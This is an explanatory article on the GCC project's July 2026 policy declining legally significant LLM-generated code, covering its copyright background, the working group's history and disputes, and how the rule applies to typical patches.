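# GCC's July 2026 ban on legally significant AI-generated code

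## What is GCC, and how does a change get into it?

The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC) is a set of free compilers, programs that turn source code into instructions a processor can run. On 29 July 2026 its steering committee, which sets the project's policy, announced that GCC would decline "legally significant" contributions that contain or derive from the output of a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text, including code. The GNU Project calls a contribution "legally significant" if it is large and original enough for copyright to matter. As a rule of thumb, that means more than about 15 lines in total from one person. The ban is provisional, and under GCC's *AI Policy* the project will review it no later than the start of 2027.

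### The compiler and the GNU Project

A processor runs only numeric instructions specific to its design, and hardly anyone writes those by hand. Programmers write in a language such as C or Fortran, and a compiler such as GCC checks the code against the language's rules and translates it into equivalent machine instructions. The compiler also rewrites the program to make it faster or smaller. In *match.pd*, for example, Gupta proposed a rule by which GCC would recognise (x - (x<0)) ^ -(x<0), which computes the absolute value of x, and replace it with a plain absolute-value operation. GCC contains many such rules. A mistake in one can break programs whose own source code is correct, so the project asks for a lot of testing before it accepts a change.

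GCC compiles C, C++, Objective-C, Fortran, Ada, Go, D, Modula-2 and COBOL. *GCC 16.1 Released* (Biener, 2026) announced experimental support for Algol 68. Most Linux distributions build their kernel and much of their other software with GCC. For this reason, *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* (It's FOSS) predicts that GCC's stance on AI will matter well beyond its own code.

GCC began as the compiler for GNU, an operating system that Richard Stallman set out to write in 1983. He wanted GNU to consist entirely of free software, which users may run, study, change and share. In 1985 he founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF), the charity that supports the GNU Project and owns the copyright in most of the compiler code that GCC accepted before 2021.

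The GNU Project's authority over GCC is less clear than GCC's name suggests. Developers set up the steering committee in 1998 to stop any single person, group or organisation from taking control of the project, and in April 1999 the FSF appointed that committee the official GNU maintainer of GCC. In June 2021 the committee described GCC as having "grown to operate as an autonomous project", but GCC's mission statement of the same date still begins by calling GCC development a part of the GNU Project (GCC, 2021). The committee adopted the AI policy for GCC alone, but expects to revise it as the GNU Project settles on its own position.

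### The path of a patch

GCC takes changes by email. A contributor writes a patch, a proposed change that lists the lines of source code to remove and add, and posts it to a public mailing list called gcc-patches. GCC's *April 2026 Archives by date* (2026) counts 3,429 messages on the list for that month. GCC also runs a website, known as a forge, where contributors can open a request much as they would on GitHub. Software on the forge forwards the patch to the mailing list, and reviewers can answer in either place.

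Most of the contributor's work comes before the email. For a change to the core of the compiler, or to the parts that handle C and C++, GCC requires a complete build on at least one kind of machine, followed by all the test suites. In this build, called a "bootstrap", the new compiler compiles its own source code, which exposes many mistakes immediately. The contributor then compares the test results with those from before the change. In the email, the contributor has to explain the problem and the fix, name the systems used for testing, and include new test cases and a ChangeLog entry, a short file-by-file summary. Gupta's patch for the absolute-value rule has eight lines of compiler code, eleven lines of test, a bug number, a ChangeLog and a signature line.

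The next steps vary a good deal, but one small patch from 2026 went through every stage in public. Antoni Boucher (user name antoyo) wanted to add a feature to *libgccjit*, a library through which other software can call on GCC to compile code. The feature would let programs using the library convert between integers and pointers (memory addresses). Boucher had written the change in December 2024. The forge mailed it to David Malcolm, the reviewer, and to the library's mailing list. Test machines at Linaro, an organisation that works on software for Arm processors, built GCC with the patch for two Arm designs, ran the test suites and reported success. Malcolm approved it on 22 May 2026, writing "Thanks; LGTM" (looks good to me). Boucher merged it into the main code and closed the request on 9 June.

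Other reviewers do more. In *ifcvt*, Jeff Law ran a patch by Andrew Pinski overnight on a private set of test machines, looked into some failures that turned out to come from a different patch, and commented on the approach before writing "OK for the trunk". The trunk is the main line of development.

According to GCC's *Read-write Git access*, a few global reviewers can approve a change to any part of the compiler. Other maintainers can approve changes only to the part they look after, such as the support for one language or one processor family. Regular contributors often have "write after approval" access, which lets them commit their own patches once the right maintainer has agreed. Newcomers ask someone else to commit their first few patches and apply for access later. Anyone with write access can commit an obvious fix without approval. The suggested test of "obvious" is whether the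 person who objects most to your work could find fault with the fix.

No software enforces these ranks. The project relies on its developers to respect them, and the steering committee can take commit rights away from someone who repeatedly ignores the testing rules.

The committee sets policy for GCC, approves new maintainers, appoints release managers and accepts major additions such as a new language. It stays out of ordinary review and acts only when someone raises an issue. A vote normally lasts two weeks. Committee members serve as individuals and do not represent their employers. The committee made the AI rule, but the maintainers apply it to each patch.

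### Copyleft and the two legal routes

Under copyright law, other people need the author's permission to copy, change or distribute a program. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), which covers GCC, gives everyone that permission, but anyone who distributes the program must make the source code available and must release any changed version they distribute under the same licence. Anyone who breaks these conditions loses the permission and infringes copyright. This use of copyright to keep later versions free is called copyleft.

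GCC therefore needs some assurance that anyone who contributes code has the right to license it under the GPLv3. It waives the paperwork for small changes. For anything significant, a contributor has two options.

The older route is copyright assignment, a signed transfer of the contributor's copyright to the FSF. A contributor emails a request form, and the FSF sends back the papers to sign. The papers can cover one change or all of a person's future work on the program. An employer may own what a programmer writes. The GNU Project's *Copyright Papers* explains that the FSF may then want a disclaimer from the employer, and that only the employer can assign the copyright if its claim is valid. If a contributor is reluctant to assign, the GNU Project also accepts a disclaimer that puts the change in the public domain. It prefers an assignment for larger changes because a single owner can enforce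 the licence without needing every author's cooperation, according to *Why the FSF Gets Copyright Assignments from Contributors* by Moglen, the FSF's former lawyer. The route is still in use. Menke (2026), for example, asked GCC for the forms in May 2026 in *Copyright assignment*.

Until 2021 GCC asked for such papers for every substantial change to the compiler. In *Update to GCC copyright assignment policy*, Edelsohn (2021) announced for the steering committee that contributors could instead use the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that came out of the Linux kernel project. A contributor makes this statement by adding a line to the patch with "Signed-off-by:" followed by a name and email address. Developers with commit access can certify all their future work by adding their names to a list.

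The text in GCC's *Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO) Sign-off* has four clauses. The signer certifies at least one of the first three, and always the fourth. In plain words:

1. I created all or part of this contribution, and I have the right to submit it under the open source licence shown in the file.
2. Or it builds on earlier work that, as far as I know, carries a suitable open source licence, and that licence allows me to submit the work, with any changes, under the same terms.
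3. Or someone who certified one of these statements gave it to me directly, and I have not altered it.
4. I understand that the project and my contribution are public, and that the record of it, including my personal details, will stay available indefinitely and may travel with the code.

For earlier work by other people, the signer vouches for the licence only "to the best of my knowledge". In the first clause, the signer states a right to submit without that qualification. The signer cannot be anonymous, but GCC accepts an established online identity in place of a legal name if people can reach the contributor about any later problem. Contributors who want to appear only under a pseudonym have to go through the FSF, which keeps the real name on its papers and publishes the pseudonym.

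Signing the DCO does not transfer copyright. In the discussion after Edelsohn's announcement, Daniel Pono Takamori of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, explained that the DCO is a way of agreeing to the licence and that copyright ownership is a separate question.

The committee said little to explain the change except that other major projects, such as Linux, worked this way. In the same discussion, Jonathan Wakely, a developer of GCC's C++ library who would later lead the drafting of the AI policy, gave a more practical reason. Work on new features for that library had already moved away from GCC's own site to avoid assignment, and other contributors wanted to follow. Relations with the FSF were also bad. Its board had taken Stallman back in March 2021, and the committee removed his name from its web page at the end of that month, according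 to a message quoted in *RMS removed from the GCC Steering Committee* (Tesio, 2021). *GCC Mission Statement* (Tesio, 2021) quotes another contributor, Gabriel Ravier, who recalled people threatening to leave GCC altogether if it remained tied to the FSF.

Mark Wielaard, a GCC developer, called the new policy "pretty bad", complained that nobody had discussed it in public first, and argued that having many separate copyright holders would make it harder to get distributors to comply with the licence. Jason Merrill, a member of the committee, thought the project was giving up little, since GCC's licence is "version 3 or later" and already allows a move to any future version of the GPL. As a result of the policy, the FSF holds the copyright in what contributors have assigned to it, and individuals or their employers hold the rest.

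### What an LLM coding tool does

The DCO dates from a time when patches were written by people, either the sender or someone else, and LLM coding tools complicate that. An LLM learns from a very large body of text, including public source code, and generates text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. In the simplest tools, a programmer types the start of a line and the editor suggests the rest, which the programmer keeps or deletes. With a chat tool, the programmer describes a whole function in English and copies the code that comes back.

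An agent is an LLM connected to software that lets it open files, edit them and run commands. Given a GCC bug report, an agent can search the source code, write a fix and a test case, build the compiler, read the error messages and try again until the tests pass. It can also draft the ChangeLog and the email. The person's contribution to the finished patch may be accepting a few suggestions in an editor or writing a one-line request.

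When GCC (2026) set up a working group on AI policy in April, it said that developers had started sending contributions written wholly or partly with LLMs to the GNU Toolchain, the family of programming tools that includes GCC.

An agent can do nearly everything Boucher did between finding the problem and posting the patch, but under GCC's policy only a human may add the "Signed-off-by:" line. That person must certify that they have the right to submit the code, however little of it they wrote.

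## Why did GCC need a rule, and how was it made?

GCC's developers argued about LLM-written code for about seven months before the project had a rule on it. In December 2025, an LLM-written patch for GCC 16 appeared in the project's bug tracker and set off a debate on the mailing list. The patch addressed a regression, a fault in something that had worked in an earlier version. GCC had rules for testing patches and for certifying the right to submit them, but none on whether reviewers should accept patches written by an LLM.

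One suggestion in that debate was to follow GNU Binutils, the sister project that supplies the assembler and linker GCC works with. Its *Add a position statement about LLM generated content* rules out LLM-generated patches, with a few exceptions, because their copyright status is "currently unclear". GCC did not decide at the time.

The question came up again on 14 March 2026, when a developer posting as Jerry D asked on the gcc mailing list whether the project had a documented policy. Jerry D thought that LLM services were getting very good at fixing bugs, and worried mainly about patches containing lines unrelated to the fix. Jeff Law replied the same day that the steering committee was trying to work out a good policy. There was still no policy on 16 April, when Richard Earnshaw, another GCC developer, pointed out that the Linux kernel had recently adopted one and asked whether GCC had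 made any progress.

### The April draft

Jonathan Wakely answered on 17 April. Wakely and Carlos O'Donell, a Red Hat developer who works on several GNU programming tools, had already written a draft. Wakely believed the steering committee was also looking into the matter, and mentioned that the FSF was working on its own policies.

The draft matched the kernel's policy on sign-off and disclosure. An LLM could not sign the DCO, and a patch written with an LLM's help should carry an "Assisted-by:" line, which discloses the tool without naming it as a co-author. The draft was much stricter about the code itself. Contributors could use AI for assistance, ideas and testing, but GCC would not accept AI-generated code.

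Wakely gave three reasons, all legal: the status of AI-generated code is unclear, such code cannot have copyright, and it does not meet the legal prerequisites for contributing to GCC. The first two are hard to reconcile, because if the law is unclear, nobody can be sure that the code has no copyright. Wakely also did not explain which prerequisite the code fails. Copyright assignment requires a copyright to assign, but the DCO requires only the right to submit the code. Later the same day, Wakely added a separate concern that an LLM might reproduce somebody else's code without the contributor knowing.

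Wakely was by then replying to Christopher Albert, who had objected to the draft partly on legal grounds but mostly from experience. Albert had developed many recent GCC patches with AI tools, which in some cases had done more than supply ideas. Albert had directed the tools, then reviewed, tested and signed off each patch, and did not think it possible to fix so many bugs so quickly without them. In Albert's view, the test should be whether a human takes full responsibility for the patch, and a strict ban would deprive GCC of a way of working that had already served it well.

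Richard Biener, who announces GCC's releases, agreed to some extent and wanted GCC to at least adopt the kernel's "Assisted-by:" lines. Biener was less comfortable about contributors with no record in the project. A policy that relies heavily on good faith is hard to extend to them, and some parts of GCC have few developers who know the code well enough to catch a convincing mistake.

Albert then admitted that the patches had carried no public mention of AI, out of fear that reviewers would reject them outright while the policy was unclear and opinions were strong. Albert had been more open with the reviewers in private, and promised to add the tag from then on. Andrew Pinski, another GCC developer, was shocked, and thought GCC should have rejected the patches at the time and should reject them now for the lack of disclosure. Pinski cited OpenJDK, the open source Java project, as an example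 of a community that rejects such patches immediately.

According to GCC Newspaper's *Policy on use of LLM tools and bug fixes* (2026), an automated digest of the mailing list, Albert had posted a link by 25 April to a list of GCC trunk commits, all made with some help from LLMs. This is better evidence than the December patch that GCC needed some kind of rule. LLM-assisted code was already in the compiler under ordinary sign-offs, its author had seen a reason to keep quiet about it, and developers disagreed about whether it belonged there but had no policy to settle the matter.

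The debate also showed how hard such a rule would be to word. Participants asked whether code counts as LLM-generated if the programmer merely accepted an editor's auto-completion. Some doubted that anyone could maintain the generated code, and others raised ecological and geopolitical objections. Participants also discussed recording the prompt in each commit and confining LLMs to local changes. According to GCC Newspaper, the first idea might help reviewers but would clutter the project's history, and the second would reduce both the risk and the benefit. The policy GCC adopted in July includes neither idea.

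### The working group

On 24 April, the steering committee approved a working group on AI policy, led by Wakely. The first volunteers were O'Donell, Sudakshina Das and Jason Merrill. O'Donell joined on behalf of the wider GNU Toolchain, hoping that its projects would adopt matching policies. Merrill sat on the steering committee, which would have to decide on the group's proposals.

Joel Sherrill, Sam James, Robin Dapp and Arthur Cohen joined later. The full list of eight comes from a news item on the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU, *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями* ("The GCC project has refused to accept significant code fragments created by neural networks") (unclestephen, 2026). Two of the eight had written the April draft, and the ban on generated code had been proposed before the group existed.

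GCC wrote on the group's page that contributors wanted to know whether they could use AI, and that the project ought to tell them. It mentioned that LLM-written contributions were arriving but did not complain about their number or quality. Other projects, including the Linux kernel, the machine emulator QEMU and some Linux distributions, had already published preliminary policies.

The heise article *AI Slop or better code* instead presented the launch in the context of open source projects struggling with "AI slop", code from people who cannot program but can now produce something that seems to work. It noted that in March the Linux Foundation had raised $12.5 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies to help maintainers cope with the growing amount of AI-generated code. Some GCC developers shared the worry about quality, as Biener's reply to Albert shows, but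 GCC had formally asked the group to solve a different problem.

The group had to draft a preliminary policy for the committee to review, and had no more than three months for its initial assessment. It also had to decide whether to issue a simpler rule immediately, such as one confirming that contributors may use LLM-based assistive technology, and leave the details to another group. The group also aimed to publish a detailed assessment citing outside sources. Its page called the assessment and justification "as important as the policy itself".

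That assessment does not seem to have been published. At the end of May the page still had "TODO" under the headings for both the assessment and the recommendation. No message title on the gcc list in July suggests an assessment, and the policy page gives no reasons for the rule. The available explanations therefore come from individual developers. Wakely gave the fullest of these from anyone in the group in his April emails, but he was defending an earlier draft and not speaking for the committee.

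### Stallman's email

The group reported to the gcc list on 29 May (GNU Tools Weekly, 2026). According to GCC Newspaper's *AI Policy Working Group Met* (2026), its members had agreed on how to work and hoped to send recommendations to the steering committee by the end of June. They had also discussed a recent email from Richard Stallman about AI policies for GNU projects.

The digest gives the subject of Stallman's email but not its content, so it doesn't show how much the email influenced the group. On 12 June O'Donell wrote that current GNU Project policy was "not to accept LLM-generated content in the projects". But according to a GNU mailing list message that mistermodal reposted in *What is the policy/attitude towards LLM contributions in GNU Emacs?*, Emacs, the GNU text editor, was still waiting for a GNU Project decision that would cover all GNU packages, and in the meantime refused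 LLM-generated code "as a precaution".

Both statements are consistent with a temporary refusal while the GNU Project decided what to do. The refusal may have come from Stallman's email, which neither statement mentions. If the refusal did apply to every GNU package, GCC's working group was mostly choosing exceptions to an existing ban. GCC still had some freedom, since its steering committee regards the project as autonomous.

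### The dispute over free Claude subscriptions

O'Donell made the remark about GNU policy in an email titled *Nominations for Anthropic's Claude for Open Source program*, and nearly lost a place in the working group because of that email. Anthropic, the company behind the LLM Claude, had been offering free subscriptions to open source maintainers since February. *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (Willison, 2026) describes the offer as six months of a plan that normally costs $200 a month, for up to 10,000 people. Applicants needed a project with at least 5,000 stars on GitHub or a million monthly downloads from npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. Those measures suit GCC badly because it does its work by email and on its own servers. Anthropic also invited applications from people who maintain something that other software quietly depends on.

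O'Donell wrote to the developers of the GNU C Library (glibc) and of GDB, the GNU debugger, asking established contributors who wanted a subscription to reply with a short account of how they would use it. O'Donell and David Edelsohn would review the proposals. Edelsohn, who had announced the 2021 change to GCC's copyright rules on behalf of the steering committee, sent a nearly identical message. The email's suggested uses for Claude were sorting bug reports, reviewing patches and doing research, since GNU policy ruled out generated content. It ended with a note that this was not an endorsement and a request that people not use the thread for their opinions about AI companies.

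Pinski (2026) replied that in that case O'Donell should not send such emails. Coverity, a commercial tool that searches source code for faults without running it, had offered free software projects a similar service for years, and Pinski asked why nobody had sent a notice about that. O'Donell (2026) replied that Coverity scans had been part of glibc's release process for almost 11 years, and that it was not for Pinski to tell the community what to do.

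Adhemerval Zanella Netto of Linaro defended the idea on practical grounds. Developers of gnulib, a GNU library of shared code, had been trying LLMs for patch review and had found real regressions, while the glibc developers were short of reviewers. Pinski answered that all this was off-topic and asked O'Donell to leave the AI working group, saying that promoting one company's product was a conflict of interest. Pinski also asked O'Donell to give up a role in enforcing the code of conduct.

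Mark Wielaard, who had opposed the 2021 copyright change, agreed that a GNU development list was the wrong place to promote a proprietary LLM service. Wielaard was not sure that the email justified removing anyone, but thought the project should avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. O'Donell disagreed on 15 June, arguing that developers should always be free to discuss non-free tools, including how to replace them, and that nobody was requiring anyone to use one. O'Donell promised to ask Wakely and the working group that Friday whether they believed O'Donell could be impartial.

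The same day, O'Donell offered to put a complete ban in place, "no LLM contributions accepted", as a stop-gap while the working group wrote its first draft. Siddhesh Poyarekar was in favour and suggested something like the Binutils policy. Other developers wanted to exempt test cases. Poyarekar did not think this would be a big problem, since developers had long copied tests from bug reports without much regard for who owned the copyright. Myers (2026) asked what would happen to non-native speakers who use an LLM to help translate their comments into English. The July policy exempts test cases and lets contributors use LLMs for translation if they check the result. Either idea may have originated outside this thread, but developers were discussing both about six weeks before the announcement.

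The argument then became more hostile. On 16 June Wielaard (2026) accused Edelsohn and O'Donell of a pattern of "maximal drama" in which they promoted corporate deals that undermined the community, then attacked the volunteers who objected and picked a needless fight with the FSF. Alexandre Oliva compared the email to spam and called it advertising for a service that works against users' freedom. Eli Zaretskii, in a message quoted by Dineen (2026), reread the original text, found no advertising in it and told the participants they should be ashamed of their tone. Dineen told them to take their "AI garbage" elsewhere.

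The first item at the working group's next meeting was whether O'Donell could be impartial. The group decided that O'Donell could, and should carry on. O'Donell reported the decision on 20 June but did not give the group's reasons.

Pinski and Wielaard had reason to worry about appearances, because O'Donell was helping to choose who would receive free subscriptions from an AI company while helping to write GCC's rules on AI. Edelsohn was in a similar position on the committee's side, though Pinski asked only O'Donell to step down. There is much less evidence that this overlap affected the rules. Two months before the email, O'Donell had co-written a draft that refused generated code, and during the dispute offered to ban LLM contributions altogether. The July policy permits the uses that the email recommended, such as research and patch review, but the April draft had already allowed AI for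 assistance and ideas.

### The announcement of 29 July

Edelsohn posted the "GCC AI Policy Announcement" to the gcc list on 29 July. The group had hoped to finish its recommendations by the end of June, and its three-month period had ended on 24 July.

The adopted policy kept the central point of the April draft, that GCC would decline LLM-generated code. It is looser than the draft as Wakely had described it, because it lets maintainers accept generated changes too small for copyright to matter, as well as generated test cases of any size.

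In unclestephen's account of the announcement, the committee itself gives few reasons for the rule. It warned that the policy is not final and that it will revisit the rule as the tools develop and the legal status of generated code becomes clearer. This suggests that legal uncertainty influenced the committee, although the committee cited it as a reason to revisit the rule rather than to adopt it. unclestephen infers from the policy's wording that the developers care most about where code comes from and whether GCC can lawfully distribute it. That inference is reasonable and agrees with what Wakely wrote in April.

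*What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (lechynte, 2026), a blog post from 1 August, calls copyright "the real driver" of the policy. It argues that the GPL works through copyright, so code without a human author weakens it. The post says test cases are exempt because a bad test is much easier to remove later than bad code. In June, Poyarekar had given a different reason: the developers had never worried much about who owned their tests. Either reason could have persuaded the working group, and without the promised assessment there is no official explanation to check them against.

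The announcement started another discussion. GCC's *July 2026 Archives by date* (2026) lists thirteen replies from seven people by the end of the month. Biener wrote four, and three members of the working group, Wakely, James and Cohen, wrote six between them.

The policy page of 22 August still describes the ban as holding "for the time being". GCC has tied the rule to the GNU Project's position, so the decision the Emacs developers were waiting for could lead GCC to reconsider it.

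## What does the policy forbid, and what does it allow?

The policy that Edelsohn announced is about 400 words long. It bans one kind of contribution, makes a few exceptions, sets duties for contributors and maintainers, and lists uses of AI that it does not cover.

GCC begins the policy by acknowledging that people hold strong and very different opinions about LLMs, and asks its developers to treat every contributor with kindness and presume good faith. They should welcome even someone whose patch breaks the policy, and explain the rules. The page sets no penalty, even for a contributor who hides the use of an LLM, which Pinski had objected to in April. Maintainers are to decline new patches that break the policy, but nobody has instructions to remove generated code already in the compiler, including whatever Albert's tools wrote.

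### The ban and the words "derived from"

"For the time being", GCC declines any legally significant contribution that contains LLM-generated content or is "derived from" it. A maintainer must therefore judge whether a contribution is big and original enough for copyright to matter, and whether any of it came from an LLM. The policy page does not define "legally significant" or mention the GNU Project's threshold of about 15 lines.

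On a literal reading, whether a contribution is legally significant depends on its total size, not the size of the generated part. Suppose a developer writes a 200-line patch by hand but lets the editor's LLM complete five of the lines. The contribution is legally significant and contains LLM-generated content, so GCC should decline all of it. If the developer had sent only those five lines, a maintainer could have accepted them. It's FOSS reads the rule this way, reporting that GCC won't take a significant contribution if "any part of it traces back to an LLM".

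The working group probably didn't mean to reject 195 handwritten lines because of five generated ones that would have been acceptable alone. But the policy doesn't resolve the questions developers raised about auto-completion in the spring. The contributor can safely either rewrite the five lines from scratch in a different way or submit them separately.

The words "derived from" mean that a contributor cannot take a large piece of code from an LLM, clean it up by hand and present it as original work, as Borisov points out in *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code*. It is unclear how much rewriting it takes before the new code no longer derives from the old.

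If a developer has an LLM generate a 60-line optimisation, then renames the variables and tidies the layout, the result is clearly derived code. The developer might instead learn from the generated version that the optimisation is possible, close the file, and write something with a different structure a week later. That seems to be allowed, because GCC lets contributors use AI for research, and finding out that an approach works looks like research. The policy has no test for the difficult case in between, where the developer keeps the generated version open and rewrites it line by line until no line is the same, but keeps the LLM's order of checks, division into functions and choice of special cases.

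Copyright law has a test for whether one work is derived from another, and since "legally significant" is already a copyright idea, a contributor could argue that GCC meant "derived" in the same sense. A derivative work takes protected expression from an earlier work, while anyone may reuse the ideas in it, so the test depends on how much protected expression survives. But the law may not protect any of the generated text. If it doesn't, nothing could derive from that text in the legal sense, and the word "derived" would have no effect in the policy.

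The other possible reading is that anything that began as LLM output stays banned, however much a person changes it. Both Borisov and It's FOSS lean towards this reading, although neither speaks for GCC. It would make the rule much stricter, and reviewers could not apply it without asking how the contributor wrote the patch. A contributor can avoid the problem by writing the code first and asking an LLM about it afterwards.

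### Small changes and imported code

GCC's maintainers are "free to accept" a generated change that is too small to be legally significant, provided that the contributor marks it clearly and it meets the usual patch requirements. For example, a six-line generated fix needs the same build, test runs and approval as a handwritten one.

A patch within the limit can still be refused, because "free to accept" does not mean obliged to accept. lechynte warns that a 14-line patch, for example, may be unwelcome if it reads like the work of a tool. Contributors also cannot get a large generated change into GCC by splitting it into small ones, because under the GNU guidelines small changes from the same person add up.

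The policy does not apply to code that GCC imports from other projects. GCC's example is *libsanitizer*, a library that helps catch memory errors and similar faults in running programs. Its code comes from LLVM, another open source compiler project, which accepts AI-assisted contributions of any size if a human takes responsibility for them. Generated code that LLVM has accepted can therefore enter GCC the next time someone updates GCC's copy of the library.

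This exemption makes sense if the aim is to make GCC's own contributors answerable for what they send, since GCC has no control over how LLVM's contributors work. It also means the policy cannot keep LLM output out of GCC's source code. The exemption covers code that does not "primarily belong" to GCC, but the policy does not specify whether the ban applies to a GCC developer's local changes to an imported file.

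### Why GCC exempts test cases

The largest exception is for tests. Maintainers may accept legally significant contributions of any size to test cases, even if an LLM generated them entirely.

Most of GCC's test cases are small programs. A test for a bug that made the compiler produce wrong answers might compile ten lines of C, run the program and check its result. GCC expects new tests with most fixes, so the exception matters for many patches. In some, such as Gupta's, the test is longer than the change to the compiler.

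Developers normally submit a fix and its test together, and the policy's wording doesn't clearly cover this case. If a developer writes a 60-line fix by hand and has an LLM generate a 40-line test for it, the patch as a whole is a legally significant contribution that contains LLM-generated content. The exception covers contributions "to test cases", but most of this patch is not a test. A maintainer would probably still accept it, because the exception would be nearly useless if it applied only to test-only patches. A contributor who wants to be sure can send the test as a separate patch.

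The policy page does not explain the exception. lechynte wrongly presents the ease of removing a bad test as part of the policy, but the technical point is sound. No other part of the compiler depends on a test, so a maintainer can delete one quickly. After two years, other developers may have written a lot of code that depends on a generated optimisation, and someone would have to rework that code to remove it. This applies whether the reason for removal is a mistake or a legal claim. Deleting a test would not undo GCC's earlier distribution of it, but it would stop the problem from growing.

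In June, during the dispute between Wielaard and O'Donell, Poyarekar wrote that an exception for tests was "probably not that big a deal" because developers had "routinely incorporated tests from bugzilla". Bugzilla is the software that runs the projects' bug trackers. People who report a compiler bug usually attach code that triggers it, which they may have taken from their own program or their employer's. A developer then fixes the bug and copies the code into the test suite.

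Poyarekar argues that a project that has accepted tests of doubtful ownership from strangers for years can't easily object to such tests from an LLM. This doesn't show that the old practice was lawful. In one respect the old practice looks riskier, because somebody almost certainly owns the code in a bug report, while possibly nobody owns the code an LLM generates. Still, Poyarekar was a developer describing, before the announcement, what the projects actually did, so the argument is better evidence of how developers were thinking than a blog post written afterwards.

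Borisov notes that tests usually reproduce a bug or check some behaviour, and that the policy treats them separately from code that becomes part of GCC. Borisov is describing the exception for tests more than arguing for it.

None of these people discuss the main technical risk, that a generated test may expect the wrong answer. A developer who trusts the test may then change correct compiler code to match it. GCC has to rely on its reviewers to notice the mistake.

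The exception is also hard to reconcile with the Developer Certificate of Origin. If an LLM generated a 200-line test "in whole", as the policy allows, none of the certificate's three clauses about the code's origin clearly applies. Perhaps choosing and checking the test counts as creating part of it, which would satisfy the first clause, but GCC has not said which clause it thinks applies.

### Disclosure and the human in charge

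Any contribution of LLM-generated content must have an "Assisted-by:" tag in its commit message, the description kept with the change in the project's history. Since GCC declines large generated changes to the compiler, in practice the tag applies to small generated changes and generated tests. GCC doesn't specify what the tag should contain, such as the model's name or version.

The word "assisted" in the tag's name is slightly misleading. A contributor who discusses a bug with an LLM for a week and then writes the fix alone does not need the tag. A contributor who has an LLM write a complete test does need it, although the LLM did more than assist. If contributors use the tag honestly, a patch without it should contain no LLM-generated content, but its author may still have used an LLM.

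GCC adds four requirements about people:

- A human who understands the changes, and is prepared to answer questions about them, must submit the contribution.
- A human must decide whether to include it.
- Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by:" line.
- An LLM may not commit code to the repository.

The first of these requirements applies to all contributions, whether or not anyone used an LLM. It lets a maintainer reject a six-line generated fix that meets every other condition if the contributor cannot explain why it works. This requirement is unrelated to copyright, since a person can have the right to submit code without understanding it.

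The second requirement is that a person, such as Malcolm, approves each patch. Maintainers may still run any tools they like on it, and Linaro's test machines did check Boucher's. The fourth requirement rules out an agent with its own commit access. The policy is less clear about an agent that drafts and sends the email because its user told it to. The user arguably submitted the patch, and if the user also understands it and will answer the reviewers' questions, GCC gets what it seems to want from the rule.

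### Uses of AI outside the policy

Contributors may use AI in many other ways, which GCC describes under the heading "Personal Use" in two paragraphs with different conditions.

The first paragraph allows tools that help people use their own computers, such as screen readers, text-to-speech, direct translation, and help with spelling and grammar. The only condition is that the contributor verifies the output. The GCC working group considered issuing an early rule on assistive technology but never did, and the July policy now covers such tools.

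This paragraph does not require contributors to keep the output out of the patch. Such a requirement would make little sense, because people who use an LLM to correct the grammar of a commit message intend to use the corrected version. This seems to settle Myers's question about non-native speakers in their favour. Contributors who can't read English well enough to check the output are in a harder position. So are those who give an LLM rough notes and get back three polished paragraphs, because that is no longer direct translation or help with grammar, and GCC does not mention commit messages that an LLM has composed.

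The second paragraph covers research, analysis, finding and reporting bugs, reviewing patches, and debugging. LLM output from these uses must stay out of the contribution, and if any of it goes in, the whole policy applies. GCC also says that people should not send LLM output verbatim in a bug report "without due consideration", and that an LLM may support human review of a patch but not replace it.

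The condition on bug reports is fairly weak. Read literally, it lets someone send an LLM's report unchanged after thinking about it and finding it accurate. A report is not a change to the source code, so GCC has less reason to care who wrote it. But reports often include a short program that triggers the bug. If an LLM wrote that program and a developer adds it to the test suite, the commit needs an "Assisted-by:" tag, though the developer may not know that it does.

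Generated code can also enter through patch review. Suppose a reviewer asks an LLM to check a 60-line patch, and the LLM finds a fault and writes a better version of one function. The reviewer may tell the contributor about the fault. But if the reviewer pastes the new function into the reply and the contributor adopts it, the patch contains LLM-generated content and GCC should decline it, even though the contributor never used an LLM.

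### Ten cases

The table applies the policy to some typical patches. It assumes that each patch is otherwise acceptable and is submitted by a person who understands it.

| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM generates a 60-line optimisation | GCC declines it | It is legally significant and consists of LLM-generated content |
| A contributor rewrites that optimisation by hand, working from the generated version | GCC probably declines it; **unclear** after heavy rewriting | The ban covers derived code, but GCC gives no test for when derivation ends |
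| An LLM generates a 6-line fix | A maintainer may accept it, with the tag | It is too small to be legally significant, unless the contributor's other small changes bring the total over the limit |
| A contributor writes 200 lines and accepts 5 from auto-completion | **Unclear**; a literal reading bars the whole patch | GCC measures the contribution, not the generated part |
| An LLM generates a 200-line test | A maintainer may accept it, with the tag | Test cases are exempt at any size |
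| A contributor writes a 60-line fix and adds a generated 40-line test | Probably acceptable, with the tag; **unclear** in a single patch | The exception covers test cases, but GCC does not mention mixed patches |
| An LLM finds a bug and a person writes the fix | GCC treats it like any other patch, and it needs no tag | Bug discovery is outside the policy if no output enters the patch |
| A contributor writes a commit message in Portuguese and an LLM translates it | Allowed | The contributor must verify the translation |
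| An LLM generates 50 lines for the GCC manual | GCC probably declines it; **unclear** | The ban is on "contributions" in general, but GCC does not mention documentation |
| An update to *libsanitizer* brings in generated code from LLVM | Allowed | Imported code is outside the policy |

The manual is the easiest of the unclear cases, and the ban probably covers it. The ban refers to "contributions" and "content", not just code. GCC also introduces the rule for test cases with "as an exception", which suggests that the ban covers everything not listed as an exception. Both It's FOSS and lechynte describe the GNU threshold as a number of lines of code or text, so a long passage of documentation can be legally significant too. One reason for doubt is that GCC left out the word "documentation", although it had a model text that used it.

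### The Binutils policy

That model was the statement GNU Binutils adopted on 13 October 2025, when Nick Clifton added it to the project's list of maintainers and rules. Its main idea is the same as GCC's, and it also allows generated changes that are not legally significant.

Unlike GCC, GNU Binutils states its copyright reason in the policy itself. It also explains that it requires a human because only a human can sign the DCO or complete a copyright assignment, and without one of these the project can't trust that it may distribute the patch under the GPL. GCC has almost the same rule on sign-offs but doesn't explain it.

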